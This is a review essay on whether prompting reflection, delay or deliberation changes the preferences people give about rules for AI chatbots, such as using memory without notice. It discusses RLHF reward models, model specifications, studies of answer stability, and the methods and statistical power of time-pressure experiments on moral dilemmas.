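# Does Prompting Reflection Change the Rules People Want AI Systems to Follow?

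## Quick answers, considered answers and the rules an AI system follows

Companies that build AI chatbots ask paid raters, users and members of the public how the chatbots should behave, and use the answers to train models or write the rules that models follow. Researchers use the term "preference elicitation" for any procedure for finding out what people want, from a choice between two replies to a long interview. One rule that developers have to decide on is whether a chatbot may draw on a user's earlier conversations to give a more useful reply without telling the user.

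Someone who meets that question in an online survey may spend five seconds on it. She remembers explaining the same problem to a helpline four times, and she ticks yes. Her answer is a snap judgment, one given at once, under time pressure or with no request to think further. Suppose the survey instead includes a reflection prompt, an instruction to think carefully, give reasons or review an answer before it counts. She writes that memory would save her from repeating herself, then notices that this doesn't justify keeping the memory secret. She may now want to say yes only if the chatbot tells her about it.

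A weekend of discussion gives people even more time to think. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about 38 proposals, including the memory rule. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants had briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, talked in small groups over video, and questioned panels of competing experts. Such structured discussion is called deliberation. The memory rule had three versions. Under the loosest, a chatbot should use past conversations "even if the user is not informed". A stricter version required that the user know, and the strictest also let the user see and delete the history. Opposition to the loosest version grew over the weekend in all four countries, while large majorities favoured the two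 versions that required the user to know.

Researchers can also slow people down by making them wait before answering (an enforced delay) or by asking them to look for reasons why their first answer might be wrong (considering the opposite). An answer given after any of these interventions is called a considered judgment. It is not necessarily better than a snap judgment, since a first reaction can be sound and a discussion can lead people astray. But when the same person's snap and considered judgments conflict, a developer has to decide which one the chatbot will follow.

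### Two routes from an answer to a chatbot

Human answers reach AI systems in two main forms, choices between concrete outputs and lists of general principles. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) compare the two in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*.

Choices between outputs feed a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read a prompt and two possible replies and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a model trained on human comparisons to score AI outputs, and further training pushes the chatbot towards replies with high scores. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

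P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores. It gives A a 50% chance of being chosen when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two. Training starts from the choices people made and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

The formula doesn't distinguish firm views from wavering ones, which matters for anyone interested in reflection. If raters choose A over B in 75% of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is about 1.1 points, whether three quarters of them firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or every rater wavers and chooses A three times in four. The raters' reasons make no difference either. Some interfaces record how strongly a person prefers a reply, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a bare choice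 before training. Meta kept a term for the strength of preference when training its open model Llama 2, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.

The choices also don't always express the raters' own views. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, its researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled edge cases with them in a shared chat room. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also screened candidates for agreement with them, with a soft cut-off at 75%. If asked to reflect, a rater working under such instructions might just apply them more carefully. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

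Language models now supply many of the comparisons, and the balance between human and AI feedback in the leading laboratories' newest models is not publicly known, though Lambert reports that these laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. A small contract for this data costs roughly $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, so doubling the time spent on each comparison would be a serious expense.

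A developer writes general principles into a constitution or model specification, a written statement of how an AI system should behave, and uses that document to train the system or judge its outputs. In the original method, Constitutional AI, a language model repeatedly revises its own reply to fit a principle drawn from the constitution. A second step resembles RLHF, but with a language model in place of the human rater. The model is given some of the principles and two replies, and its choice between the replies becomes training data for a reward model. A sentence that a few people spent weeks drafting can therefore be used to generate a great many quick comparisons, all made by a model.

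Both kinds of document are in current use. Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* (2026) as the final authority on its vision for its model Claude, and says Claude uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The company asked outside experts for comments while writing it. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI also reports that public feedback, including efforts to gather democratic input, has led to many changes since the first version in 2024.

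Such documents cover the memory rule only in part. OpenAI's most recent revision, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026, arranges the guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. But OpenAI counts memory itself among the product features that surround the model, so whether a user gets a notice depends partly on product design. The public's answers can influence product design too. Meta states in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the weekend's findings informed its strategy on chatbot memory.

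### Case judgments and rule judgments

RLHF collects case judgments, which are verdicts on one concrete situation or one pair of AI responses. A constitution needs rule judgments, which are verdicts on a general principle that an AI system would apply to many cases. A small example shows why a rule judgment can't be treated as the sum of a person's case judgments.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe. One reply is low in sugar because the user mentioned diabetes three months earlier, and the other doesn't take the diabetes into account. Most raters would probably choose the first. But they aren't told whether the user knows that the chatbot keeps old conversations, so their choice doesn't show whether they think users should be told. They could, without contradicting themselves, prefer replies that draw on memory and reject a rule that lets the chatbot use memory without telling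 users. A reward model trained on their choices would still favour replies that use memory.

The replies in a pair also differ in ways unrelated to the rule. Lambert describes known biases towards long answers and certain kinds of formatting, and a rater who picks the reply that uses memory may just like its tone. More time might help the rater ignore the tone. Reflection would then have a real effect on the rater's judgment of the case, but we would learn nothing from it about what the rater thinks of the rule.

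A different weakness of rule judgments is that people have to think of the cases themselves. A person who approves of memory without notice may be picturing recipes, and may never think of a shared family computer or a conversation about leaving a spouse. Anthropic says it relies less on specific rules partly because they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. OpenAI compares the problem to that of a written constitution, which cannot cover every case in advance, so case law has to fill it in. Reflecting on a rule may largely mean thinking up such cases, whereas a rater comparing two replies already has the case on the screen.

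*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by the machine learning researchers Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), acknowledges that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes a more direct task than answering a question about abstract preferences, and that judgments of clear differences in quality probably rest on stable preferences. The researchers worry about contested or unfamiliar matters, such as political neutrality or emotional support, where a rater may have no settled view and form one on the spot. By that reasoning, judgments about cases and opinions about rules can each be either stable or unsettled. Choosing between two recipes is easy, but a choice between two replies to a grieving user may be just as unsettled as an opinion on a rule.

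An experiment that finds a shift in case judgments after a delay is therefore weak evidence that rule judgments would also shift, and the reverse inference is no stronger. Results about one kind of judgment can suggest what to look for in the other, but researchers still have to test the other directly.

### Fast and slow thinking

Much of the research on reflection starts from the dual-process account in psychology, which holds that people think in two ways. Fast thinking, often called System 1, is automatic, takes little effort and often comes with a feeling of certainty. Slow thinking, or System 2, is deliberate and draws on limited attention, so tiredness, distraction or a deadline can prevent it.

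The psychologist Joshua Greene applied the account to moral judgment. His best-known examples are two dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In one, a bystander can pull a switch that diverts the trolley from five people towards one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of pulling the switch but not of pushing the man, although each action would sacrifice one person to save five. Greene argues that the push triggers a fast emotional response, which supports a duty not to harm, while counting lives requires slow thinking. If he is right, people who think longer should be more likely to judge by outcomes and less likely to judge by duties, and hurrying people should have the opposite effect.

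Experimenters can test this hypothesis by varying how much time people have to answer. Jonathan Haidt, another psychologist, has argued for a well-known rival view, that moral reasoning mostly justifies a verdict intuition has already reached. If Haidt is right, extra time will often lead to longer explanations but the same answers.

Applying Greene's prediction to rules for AI requires care. Telling users about memory looks like a duty and better replies look like an outcome, so the prediction implies that people who think longer should become more willing to drop the notice. The forum participants became less willing, but this does not refute Greene, because a weekend with briefing papers and experts gave them new information as well as time. Support for notice can also rest on either duty or outcomes. A person may want notice because secrecy is wrong in itself, or because users who discover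 it will stop trusting the chatbot. A trolley dilemma fixes the consequences and sets them against a duty, but questions about chatbots seldom separate the two so clearly.

### What reflection could change

Reflection might shift the average answer. If 60 people in 100 at first approve of an AI system keeping memories without notice, and only 45 approve after thinking, the practice has lost majority support. Most experiments look for this kind of effect, which changes both which reply wins a comparison and which principle has majority support.

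A reflection prompt might change how consistent people's answers are without changing the average. For example, a group might split evenly both before and after the prompt, but beforehand many members would answer differently if asked again the next day, while afterwards each sticks to one side. The average is the same, but the later answers carry more information about what these people want. If the raters in a comparison waver but lean the same way, greater consistency also widens the gap between scores. When the share who choose A rises from 60% to 80%, the Bradley-Terry gap grows from about 0.4 to about 1.4.

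After reflection, the verdict can also stay the same while its reasons or conditions change. The survey respondent who still wanted memory, for example, now wanted notice too. A yes-or-no survey will miss this change, and so will a forced choice between two replies. A written rule can include a condition, so the three versions of the memory proposal in the Meta forum could record a distinction that would probably never reach a reward model.

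All three possibilities assume that people already have a preference to reflect on. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a long line of behavioural research in which people form preferences when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. On that view, reflection may help create a considered judgment, rather than give a clearer picture of a preference the person already had.

Few experiments test any of this directly on rules for AI. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) come close in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. They had 30 people talk through an agent's behaviour with a language model that asked about their reasons, and then label 50 scenarios. A reward model built from the dialogues predicted those labels 9–12% more accurately than a version without the reflective exchange. But the labels were judgments about cases, not rules, and people gave them only after the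 dialogue, so the study does not show whether reflection changed anyone's view. Participants in the Meta forum did answer questions about rules before and after, but the forum combined reading, expert answers and discussion in one treatment. Many more experiments test how delay and reason-giving affect moral judgment in general, often with dilemmas like Greene's. Most people have long-held views about killing and lying, but far fewer have them about what a chatbot may remember, which could make those answers easier to change, whether through reflection or by accident.

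## How to tell a real change of view from noise

Suppose a person says in a survey on Monday that a chatbot may use old conversations without notice. On Thursday she reads a reflection prompt, answers the same question again and says it may not. The prompt may have changed her answer, but she might have given the same answer without it. People often change their answers without being given a reason to, so researchers measuring the effect of reflection first need to know how much answers change without it.

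### How often people contradict themselves

The evidence closest to the memory rule is a small retest of case judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten of the people judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 pairs, or 68%. They chose the same reply 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, but 59% of the time when they had called it only slightly better, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. Ten people are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the researchers were concerned enough about the inconsistency to test their reward model only on the strong preferences.

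In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same questions many more times. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, judging 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. In one of these pairs, a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years competed with one who would gain 20 years and had waited three. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but their results come from the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

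The researchers measured response stability, the share of repeated askings in which a person gives their own most frequent answer. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. Average stability was about 99% for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. For the controversial pairs it ranged from 85.8% to 89.7%, so people departed from their usual answer 10–14% of the time. (In the abstract, the researchers put the range at 10–18%.) Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair.

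A departure rate of 14% sounds modest. But a before-and-after study compares two answers, and either one can be the unusual one. If a person gives her usual answer with probability 0.86, and her two answers are independent, the chance that they differ is

0.86 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.86 = 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24

A person who gives her usual answer 86% of the time would contradict herself about 24% of the time when asked twice, even with no intervention (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24). The rate for a whole group is somewhat lower because some people waver more than others. If half the group never wavers and the other half give their usual answer 72% of the time, the average is still 86%, but only about 20% of the group will give two different answers. The 68% agreement in the memory retest is consistent with people giving their usual answer 80% of the time, since the same formula predicts that 32% would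 change their answer (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32).

Random switches mostly cancel out in a group's average. Suppose 50 people usually approve of a rule and 50 usually reject it, and each gives their usual answer 86% of the time. About 50 will approve each time the group is asked. But about 12 of the 50 who first approved will reject the rule the second time, and about 12 others will switch the opposite way. If the second asking followed a reflection prompt, a researcher who reported only that 24% of supporters withdrew their support would be mistaking noise for an effect of the prompt.

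Noise can also hide part of a real change. If reflection turned 10 of those 100 people from usual supporters into usual opponents, the number expressing support would fall by only about 7, because 14% of the people on each side give the opposite of their usual answer.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the kidney study and analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, these people gave an answer other than their usual one 6–20% of the time, and did so more often on pairs with many trade-offs.

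Research on moral judgment in general gives similar rates. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six trolley-style dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. Almost half the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean the first ratings predicted the second perfectly.

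Asking about a general principle evidently doesn't guarantee a steady answer, even though a principle has no distracting details. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two retests of a questionnaire about general moral statements, on matters such as fairness and loyalty. Correlations ran from 0.68 to 0.82 in one retest and from 0.46 to 0.75 in the other. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared dilemmas with two questionnaires of this type and found about the same stability in each. None of these researchers retested people's views on a rule for AI.

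### Hard cases and slow answers

The difficulty of a choice is the clearest predictor of whether a person will change her answer. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight she gave to each detail about a patient, then added up the weights to score the two patients she was choosing between. The closer the two scores, the less stable her answers tended to be. This is a problem for anyone who trains a model on such choices, because the close calls that reveal the most about where her preference switches from one patient to the other are also the noisiest.

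Unstable answers were slower, too. On each of the three controversial pairs in the larger study, people took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds when they stuck to it. If haste caused the instability, one would expect the opposite. Excluding quick answers didn't raise average stability either, which was 93.1% over all repeated pairs and 92.1% among answers that took at least nine seconds. These results don't show that longer thinking makes people waver, because participants set their own pace, and a hard pair probably both slows people down and makes them less sure. An experimenter would have to control thinking time to measure its effect.

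The larger study also included something close to a very brief reflection prompt. After each choice, a window told participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs, including the controversial ones. The researchers didn't run the task without the window, so its effect is unknown. Still, people nearly always confirmed their answers, even on the hard pairs, where they quite often answered differently on another day.

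Some of these changes might not be noise, because people may have thought about the question between sessions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought their participants back a third time to find out whether they had changed their minds for reasons. In *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), a post on the philosophy blog Imperfect Cognitions, they report examining three possible explanations of the instability and finding no evidence for any of them.

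Keswani and colleagues found some orderly change. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to see which details about the patients that person relied on. People whose answers were stable relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore a shortcut and respect a settled view, but both produce the same choices. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which of the two happened, and that finding out also requires asking people for their reasons.

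### Noise in the data that trains chatbots

Few feedback datasets contain repeated questions to the same rater, so this kind of instability usually goes unnoticed. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for it in two public datasets, looking in particular for what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion but reply because they were asked. In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater gave identical material scores at least 15 points apart, and they classed 25 as non-attitudes. They picked these cases for their conflicting scores, so the count can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

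Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They divided the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five raters at random and took the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. But their appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the consistent raters were kept and 11 when only the inconsistent ones were. Seventeen out of 150 is about 11%, and the 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts together.

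A deeper problem is that no rater in this dataset saw the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues counted a rater as inconsistent if her scores within one theme, such as self-harm, varied a lot compared with random sets of her own scores. But they chose prompts that range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. The consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and some of them may just be stricter. Li and colleagues also deliberately included many borderline prompts, where a majority label flips most easily. The analysis is therefore poor evidence about how many raters lack real views, but better evidence that removing raters can change the verdict, which is a reason to be careful with any filter.

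In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters recognise their own choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After half of the comparisons, they saw a page with the reply they had chosen and explained why it was better. On four of these pages per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected reply instead. Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness". According to Wu, people noticed 13% of swaps in the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, and between a third and a half in experiments on moral and political attitudes.

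The written explanations make the result harder to interpret. In 42 of the 200 cases, people praised features of the reply they had rejected. In 69 cases their reasons still fitted the reply they had picked, and in 71 the reasons were too vague to match to either. Some participants probably kept their original preference but either missed the swap or noticed it and didn't like to object. Nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The swap was hard to spot because the page showed only one reply, with no label.

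This experiment is weak evidence that preferences are unstable, because nobody in it chose twice. But if people can write a plausible defence of a choice they never made, researchers studying reflection can't treat a written defence as proof that reasoning produced the choice.

Wu also measured how noise affects a reward model by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in part of a training set. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on new pairs, which a developer would hardly notice. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies was more sensitive. In the smaller model, it halved once about 16% of the labels were swapped, and in the larger model, once about 33% were. Swapping labels on the closest pairs did far more damage than swapping them on clear ones, and the kidney studies found that people wavered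 most on close pairs.

### Separating reflection from noise

An experiment on sleep shows why researchers need an untreated group. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices in moral dilemmas*, Cellini, Lotto and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 40 people to nap at midday and 20 to stay awake. Everyone judged one set of dilemmas at 9 in the morning and another at 5 in the afternoon. In the afternoon, both groups found it less acceptable to sacrifice one person for several. Since the change also occurred in people who hadn't napped, the nap can't explain it. The cause could have been the time of day, practice with such questions or the new dilemmas.

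The same logic applies to reflection. Suppose researchers ask people to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is for a chatbot to use old conversations without telling users. They randomly assign half the people to a reflection prompt and the other half to an unrelated task of the same length, then ask everyone for a second rating.

| Group | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
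| Reflection prompt | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Unrelated task | 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 |

The difference-in-differences is the change in the treated group minus the change in the untreated group over the same period:

(4.0 − 5.0) − (4.6 − 5.0) = −1.0 − (−0.4) = −0.6

In a before-and-after study of the treated group alone, the prompt would have appeared to cause the full one-point change. Subtracting the control group's change removes the 0.4 points that people would have moved anyway, provided that both groups would have moved equally without the prompt. Random assignment makes that true on average. If people choose whether to take part, those who do may follow AI news more closely and be changing their views for other reasons. The same concern applies to public forums whose control groups were not chosen at random.

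A rating taken right after the prompt can't show whether the new view lasts, so researchers should retest both groups, perhaps a week later. If the treated group returns to the untreated group's level, the prompt changed people's answers but probably not their views. Asking the same question several times can also show whether reflection makes people more consistent, even if the average doesn't change. If people gave their usual answer to a two-option question 92% of the time instead of 86%, the chance that two answers from one person differ would fall from 24% to about 15%.

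For routine feedback work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. By their estimate, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 job. Rule judgments are harder to retest, because a question about a rule is easy to remember and people may repeat their earlier answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between sessions to make their dilemmas less familiar, but a rule has no characters to rename, and rewording it may change its meaning.

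Researchers also need to check that the prompt caused any reflection, since people can click past an instruction to think carefully. Time on the page is a poor check because people may be doing something else while the page is open. Written reasons are better but, given Wu's result, not conclusive. One reasonable check is to ask people in both groups which considerations they weighed, and have someone count them without knowing who was in which group. If neither the counts nor the ratings differ, the prompt failed and the study doesn't show whether reflection has an effect.

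Excluding people who didn't follow the instruction can create a false effect. Suppose 60 of every 100 people find a question easy and answer within five seconds, and 70% of them approve of the rule. The other 40 find it hard and need ten seconds, and 40% of them approve. Overall approval is 58%. Now researchers give one group a seven-second deadline and discard everyone who misses it. If the deadline changes nobody's answer or speed, only the people who found the question easy remain, and 70% of them approve. Time pressure then seems to have raised approval by 12 points.

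Excluding slow answers can bias the result, because in the kidney studies they came disproportionately from people who were departing from their usual choice. At least one time-pressure experiment, on driving decisions, excluded answers by response time. It is safer to place attention checks before random assignment and then keep everyone in the analysis, in the group they were assigned to. This lowers the measured effect when some people ignore the prompt. If half ignore it and it moves the rest by 0.6 points, the measured effect is 0.3 points, which is also what a developer could expect from using that prompt on similar people.

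### How many people it takes

Even a well-designed experiment will miss a small effect if it has too few participants. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two groups of equal size and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If ratings in the invented experiment have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an effect of 0.6 points is 0.4 standard deviations, and about 100 people per group are enough to detect it.

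Detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, about the size of the pooled effect in experiments on time pressure, takes about 4,360 people per group. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, an effect this size would be a shift from 50% to 53%. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the effect size.

Researchers can recruit fewer people if they use each person's first rating. Analysing the change between ratings, instead of the second rating alone, removes some of the lasting differences between people. With the correlation of 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found between the two ratings, this would take about 3,000 people per group, or about 2,500 with a regression that adjusts for the first rating. If the correlation were below 0.5, subtracting the first rating would add more noise than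 it removed, and ratings on unfamiliar questions about AI might be that weakly correlated.

A study with 50 people per group that compares only final answers has about a 6% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, hardly better than its 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. A null result from such a study therefore can't rule out a small effect. For a result to be significant, the measured difference must be at least 0.39 standard deviations, so if the true effect is 0.06, any significant estimate will be more than six times too large or in the wrong direction.

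## Time pressure and enforced delay

Many experimenters study how reflection affects people's answers by hurrying some participants, giving others more time or making them wait, and comparing the answers. A developer could easily do the same, for example by locking the buttons on a feedback form for 15 seconds. It is less certain whether the answers would change. Time pressure had a large effect in experiments on self-driving cars, but its average effect across dozens of studies of moral dilemmas is close to zero.

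### Deadlines, waiting periods and mental load

Besides deadlines and enforced delays, experimenters use mental load, giving people a second task that occupies their attention without limiting their time. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) asked some participants to remember seven-digit numbers such as 7584930 while they judged trolley-style dilemmas, and gave others easy numbers such as 112. Rehearsing digits should leave people less attention for slow thinking.

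All of these methods can change more than the amount of reflection. A deadline may keep people from understanding the question. In their main experiment, Tinghög and colleagues gave half the participants at most 35 seconds per dilemma and made the other half wait at least 35 seconds before answering. Their version of the footbridge dilemma is about 120 words long. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 30 seconds to read it, so the deadline leaves her five seconds to decide. If she skims, she may miss an important detail. In the waiting group, she would spend most of the required delay reading, with only five seconds of it left for thinking. Experimenters can avoid both problems by starting the clock after people have read the case.

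People can use a waiting period to reread the question, but they may also lose interest and pick up their phones. During a long wait, they can learn new facts. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a paper on how people's judgments of AI outputs shift, notes that later evaluations often draw on information people lacked at first. Suppose a chatbot advises a tenant on a dispute with her landlord. If she has to wait 15 seconds before rating the advice, she can think about it but is unlikely to learn anything new. After a week, she may have followed the advice and seen how the landlord reacted, so a changed rating would be weak evidence about the effect of thinking.

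Adding mental load doesn't work if people give up on the extra task. In Tinghög and colleagues' experiment, everyone given easy numbers to memorize recalled both of them, but only 76% of those given long numbers did. Some of those who didn't may have stopped rehearsing the numbers and given the dilemmas their full attention.

### The self-driving car studies

In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) report seven studies on what a self-driving car should do when someone is certain to die. They adapted their drawings from the Moral Machine, an online platform that had already collected millions of such decisions. In Study 1, the car could stay on course and kill a pedestrian, or swerve and kill its only passenger. Each participant imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and clicked on the outcome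 they thought the car should be programmed to choose.

The researchers randomly gave the 807 American participants either five or 30 seconds to answer, with a countdown on the screen. The survey software accepted late answers, so the researchers afterwards set a cut-off at seven seconds and removed people in the five-second group who took longer and people in the 30-second group who took less. Among the 609 who remained, 21.5% of the hurried participants sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with more time.

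Frank and colleagues expressed the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who don't, so the raw percentages give

(0.215 / 0.785) / (0.365 / 0.635) ≈ 0.274 / 0.575 ≈ 0.48

After the researchers adjusted for perspective, age, gender and driving habits, the odds ratio for the deadline was 0.44, where 1 would mean that the deadline made no difference.

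| Study | Lives at stake | Data behind the estimate | Odds ratio for the deadline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One passenger or one pedestrian | Study 1 | 0.44 (0.30–0.65) |
| 2 | The same, but the car kills the passenger unless it swerves | Studies 1 and 2 | 0.46 (0.35–0.61) |
| 3 | Two adult passengers or one pedestrian | Studies 2 and 3 | 0.37 (0.27–0.52) |
| 4 | An adult and a child in the car, or one pedestrian | Studies 3 and 4 | 0.24 (0.16–0.35) |
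| 7 | One, two or four people on each side | Study 7 | 0.71 (0.65–0.79) |

The estimates for Studies 2 to 4 each reuse data from the previous study, so the table contains fewer independent results than it appears to. Study 4's data alone gave an odds ratio of 0.30. Studies 5 and 6 had no deadline and examined other questions, such as whether it mattered where the passenger sat. In both, people who voluntarily took longer sacrificed the pedestrian more often.

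Study 7 took place in a laboratory in Denmark, where 128 people made 84 decisions each, with either five or 60 seconds per decision. When someone ran out of time, the software skipped the dilemma and brought it back later, so the researchers didn't have to exclude anyone. Averaged over the three perspectives, participants with five seconds sacrificed the pedestrians in about 42% of decisions, compared with about 50% for those with 60 seconds. Features of the dilemmas had larger effects than time pressure. Having four passengers instead of one multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 4.59, and showing a pedestrian who crossed on red multiplied them by 3.63.

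### How much of the effect is real

The researchers removed 198 people (24.6% of the sample) from Study 1 because of their response times, and 27% to 29% from Studies 2 to 4. Sorting people by speed can create a difference by itself. This is a practical concern because slower people in Studies 5 and 6 chose differently even without a deadline.

Suppose the 198 people came equally from two groups of the same size. The exclusions could then explain the whole effect of the deadline only if the people removed from the hurried group had sacrificed the pedestrian about 46 percentage points more often than those removed from the other group (15 × 0.754 / 0.246 ≈ 46). A gap that large is possible but unlikely. The exclusions probably inflated the effect but did not create all of it, which would also fit the smaller effect in the laboratory, where everyone stayed in the analysis.

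The laboratory result is less precise than its narrow interval suggests. The regression used 10,752 decisions from only 128 people, an average of 84 each, and the article mentions no adjustment for repeated answers from the same person. If two answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error should be about √(1 + 83 × 0.2) ≈ 4.2 times as large. The interval would then run from about 0.47 to 1.07, which would no longer rule out the possibility that the deadline had no effect.

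Even if the effect is real, its meaning is unclear. Frank and colleagues conclude that hurried people rely more on duties and unhurried people more on outcomes, as Greene's theory predicts. But in Studies 1 and 2 one person dies either way, so counting lives favours neither choice. They acknowledge this, and added a second passenger in Study 3 to create a conflict between duties and outcomes. Among people with more time, the second passenger raised the share who sacrificed the pedestrian by between 9 and 36 percentage points, depending on the perspective. Among hurried people, the change ranged from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 7.

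That pattern fits Greene's theory, but it would also appear if some hurried people didn't notice the second passenger and so answered the question from Study 2. The groups were also small. After the researchers excluded people for their response times, Study 3 had 286 participants in six groups, and the most striking contrast (4.3% of hurried people against 60.0% of the others) comes from the two groups who imagined being the pedestrian.

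Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object to treating any such choice as a sign of how someone reasoned. The inference works only if people reason solely from outcomes or duties, each kind of reasoning always leads to the same choice, and nobody makes a mistake. A person might spare the pedestrian because pedestrians have right of way, or because the passenger accepted a risk by getting into the car, or might simply click at random. Random clicking can't explain the result of Study 1, however, because it would have pushed the hurried group towards 50%, and that group was further from 50% than the other group.

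### Later driving experiments

Three later experiments also limited the time for similar choices, with smaller or uncertain effects. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) showed eight scenarios to 406 people and let them answer "no preference". About half had 15 seconds per scenario, and the rest had no limit. The hurried group wanted the car to swerve, sparing the pedestrians and endangering the passengers, in 64% of their answers, compared with 61% for the other group. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the article mentions no adjustment for each person giving up to eight answers. The time limit was also mild, since people in a pretest had taken 15.5 seconds on average.

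Tolmeijer and colleagues attribute the difference to an instinct to swerve when something is in the road. In *Think Fast*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, Miles had the same people choose with and without a seven-second limit. Under the limit, they were 1.23 times more likely to avoid pedestrians but also 1.32 times more likely to keep the car in its lane, which doesn't fit that explanation.

*Null hypothesis significance testing vs. Bayesian inference using generalized linear mixed models* (Dalla Bona, Spoto and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with fewer of these weaknesses. The researchers published their plan in advance, kept all 185 participants in the analysis and started timing only after people had read the case. Participants imagined being the passenger of a car that had to sacrifice either them or three people crossing the road. One group had at most seven seconds to decide, another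 had to wait at least 60 seconds, and a control group could take as long as it liked. Averaged over three dilemmas, the hurried group sacrificed the passenger 65% of the time, the delayed group 55% and the control group 59%.

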